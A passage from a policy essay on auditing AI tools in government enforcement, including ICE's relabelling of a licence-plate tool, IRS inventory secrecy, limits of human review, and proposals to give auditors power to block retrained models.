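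The Department of Agriculture (USDA), which inspects meat plants, had a similar problem with its list of AI systems. It reported about 84 uses but relied on staff to declare them once a year. Its inspector general warned that self-reporting "can create a false sense of security", according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. MeriTalk reported that the department had also missed the April deadline for the minimum practices. USDA agreed to all four recommendations in the inspector general's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), which include reviewing the list continually and assessing each AI tool's risks before allowing it on the network.

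Mackler reports that advocacy groups obtained records through a lawsuit, and that these show ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024. The public inventory from DHS, which oversees ICE, listed 23 at the time. DHS decides which tools are too sensitive to list, so the gap does not prove that it broke the rules. But its inspector general found that DHS had not done enough to show that its AI systems complied with the required practices.

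FedScoop found that in the inventory DHS revised in July 2026, ICE had moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to pilot status and deleted every entry about its safeguards, which had previously read "in-progress". According to DHS, the tool had been operational since September 2025. Pilots limited in scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices, so the new label may have spared ICE from having to switch the tool off. Customs and Border Protection also stopped classing an identity app for travellers as high-impact and deleted its earlier descriptions of the app's safeguards.

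DHS gave no reason for either change and did not reply to FedScoop before publication. It did explain why it downgraded a visa database, saying that officers use it as a search tool and not as the principal basis for any decision. It also upgraded an airport screening tool to high-impact and described the tool's safeguards. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the current administration's minimal transparency standards.

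### Who counts as independent

The people with the best access to an enforcement system are often the least independent of it. PredPol's founders could analyse a randomised trial of their own software, and Axon's employees could study the company's drafts. The reporters who examined Rotterdam's welfare model were independent, but they had to obtain the model before testing it.

M-25-21 requires an independent review as part of each impact assessment, but the reviewer can work for the same agency as long as they did not help develop the system. Such a reviewer may spot technical mistakes, but they are in a weaker position to recommend withdrawing a system that their own director has praised.

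Inspectors general have more protection and can demand internal documents, but a president can remove them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including USDA's. GAO answers to Congress, so it is more independent of the agencies it examines. Either office may lack staff who can retrain a language model, so a sensible arrangement would be for it to obtain the records and hire outside specialists to run the tests. The audited agency and its vendor should have no say in choosing the specialists or deciding whether to publish the report.

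The European Commission's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their systems, preserve data and admit outside auditors it appoints. But its exclusive authority covers an organisation that uses one of these systems only if that organisation is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. National authorities therefore still supervise a police force that buys a commercial system.

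### What agencies may keep secret

Of the 126 AI uses in the IRS inventory, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a tax evader who knew the score that triggers an audit could stay just below it. Karanicolas proposes that agencies withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm enforcement and that harm outweighs the public interest in knowing.

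By that standard, an agency could keep its current scoring rules and next month's targets from the public. It would have trouble justifying secrecy about where its training records came from or how last year's inspections were spread across districts. Publishing the district figures could do some harm, because businesses in South might learn that inspectors don't visit them, but the agency could resume visits there before publishing. These concerns don't justify withholding data from an auditor bound to confidentiality.

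The EU AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that this monitoring should not cover police forces' "sensitive operational data". The Act defines such data narrowly, as operational data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A police force that stretched the term to cover all its patrol logs would withhold the evidence the provider needs to detect a feedback loop.

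Hiding a system's findings from the people affected can also remove a source of corrections. US Citizenship and Immigration Services uses a tool that flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny. Mackler writes that the agency does not tell applicants about the flags and that officers need special permission to raise the tool's findings in an interview. Without that permission, an applicant has no chance to explain an innocent coincidence, and the file will contain no evidence that the flag was wrong for a later model to learn from.

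### Why human review may not break a loop

Karanicolas cautions that human review of AI output is not always meaningful, although agencies often respond to concerns about AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Mackler adds that a rushed or deferential reviewer can miss the model's mistakes. ICE has planned to have nearly 30 contractors search social media for leads around the clock, and it has bought access to a platform that can analyse more than eight billion posts a day. That is about 270 million posts a day per contractor, so the contractors can look only at what the software selects.

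As with ICE's lead-finding tool, even flawless reviewers with plenty of time cannot check cases the model never put forward. Review is more useful against loops in which the model learns from false records. Reviewers could contact a sample of the taxpayers whose missing replies the IRS had counted as errors and find out how many had filed correctly. For review to help with case selection, reviewers would also have to see cases the model ranked low, without knowing their scores, and have the authority to send an inspector.

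### The power to stop a system

An auditor who can only recommend changes depends on the agency's willingness to make them. GAO's recommendation on the no-change rate in tax audits was still open more than a year after the IRS accepted it. OMB has a rule on discontinuing systems, but agencies largely apply it to themselves. DHS posted its safeguards about three months after the deadline, and a policy analyst quoted by FedScoop asked what had happened with the unreported systems in the meantime.

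Pressure to adopt AI quickly can also weaken an agency's internal oversight. According to FedScoop, the inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs found that leaders' wish to reduce barriers to innovation had influenced how they decided to oversee AI chat tools. The OMB memorandum that sets the minimum practices also encourages agencies to cut unnecessary bureaucracy.

An audit helped to end the Los Angeles Police Department's LASER program, which ranked people with a points system. Each contact with an officer could add a point, so a stop prompted by the ranking could raise the person's rank. In March 2019 the police commission's inspector general reported that officers had selected and recorded people inconsistently, and the department ended the program the following month. Activists had already been campaigning against the program, so the audit was probably not the only cause.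 The audit also came from an office that reported to the department's civilian overseers, who could act on it.

Other cases in which agencies dropped a system offer less evidence about audits. Amsterdam dropped its welfare model after the city's own pilot went badly, which shows the value of testing a system before its use becomes routine. ICE has retired Hurricane Score, more than seven years after first using it, but FedScoop's account gives no official reason. Nobody outside ICE can therefore tell whether the feedback loop Mackler describes contributed to the decision, or whether a replacement will use the same input.

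One argument against giving auditors a veto is that they could wrongly switch off a useful model, and inspectors would then find fewer dangerous kitchens or leaking drums. A narrower power would avoid most of that harm. The agency could keep using its current model but could not release a retrained version until the auditor approved it. If the auditor wrongly refused, the agency would miss a few months of updates, whereas a mistaken approval could add another round of skewed records. Only more serious findings, such as wrongful arrests, would justify switching off the current model.

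The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to assess how a new system will affect privacy before they use it. Records from the lawsuit show that the asylum tool went into use nationwide before the agency had approved its assessment. Mackler proposes using existing law to suspend any system that lacks a completed and public assessment. A privacy assessment would not detect a feedback loop by itself, but it would have to describe what data the system collects and where they go, and an auditor could use that description to start tracing records.
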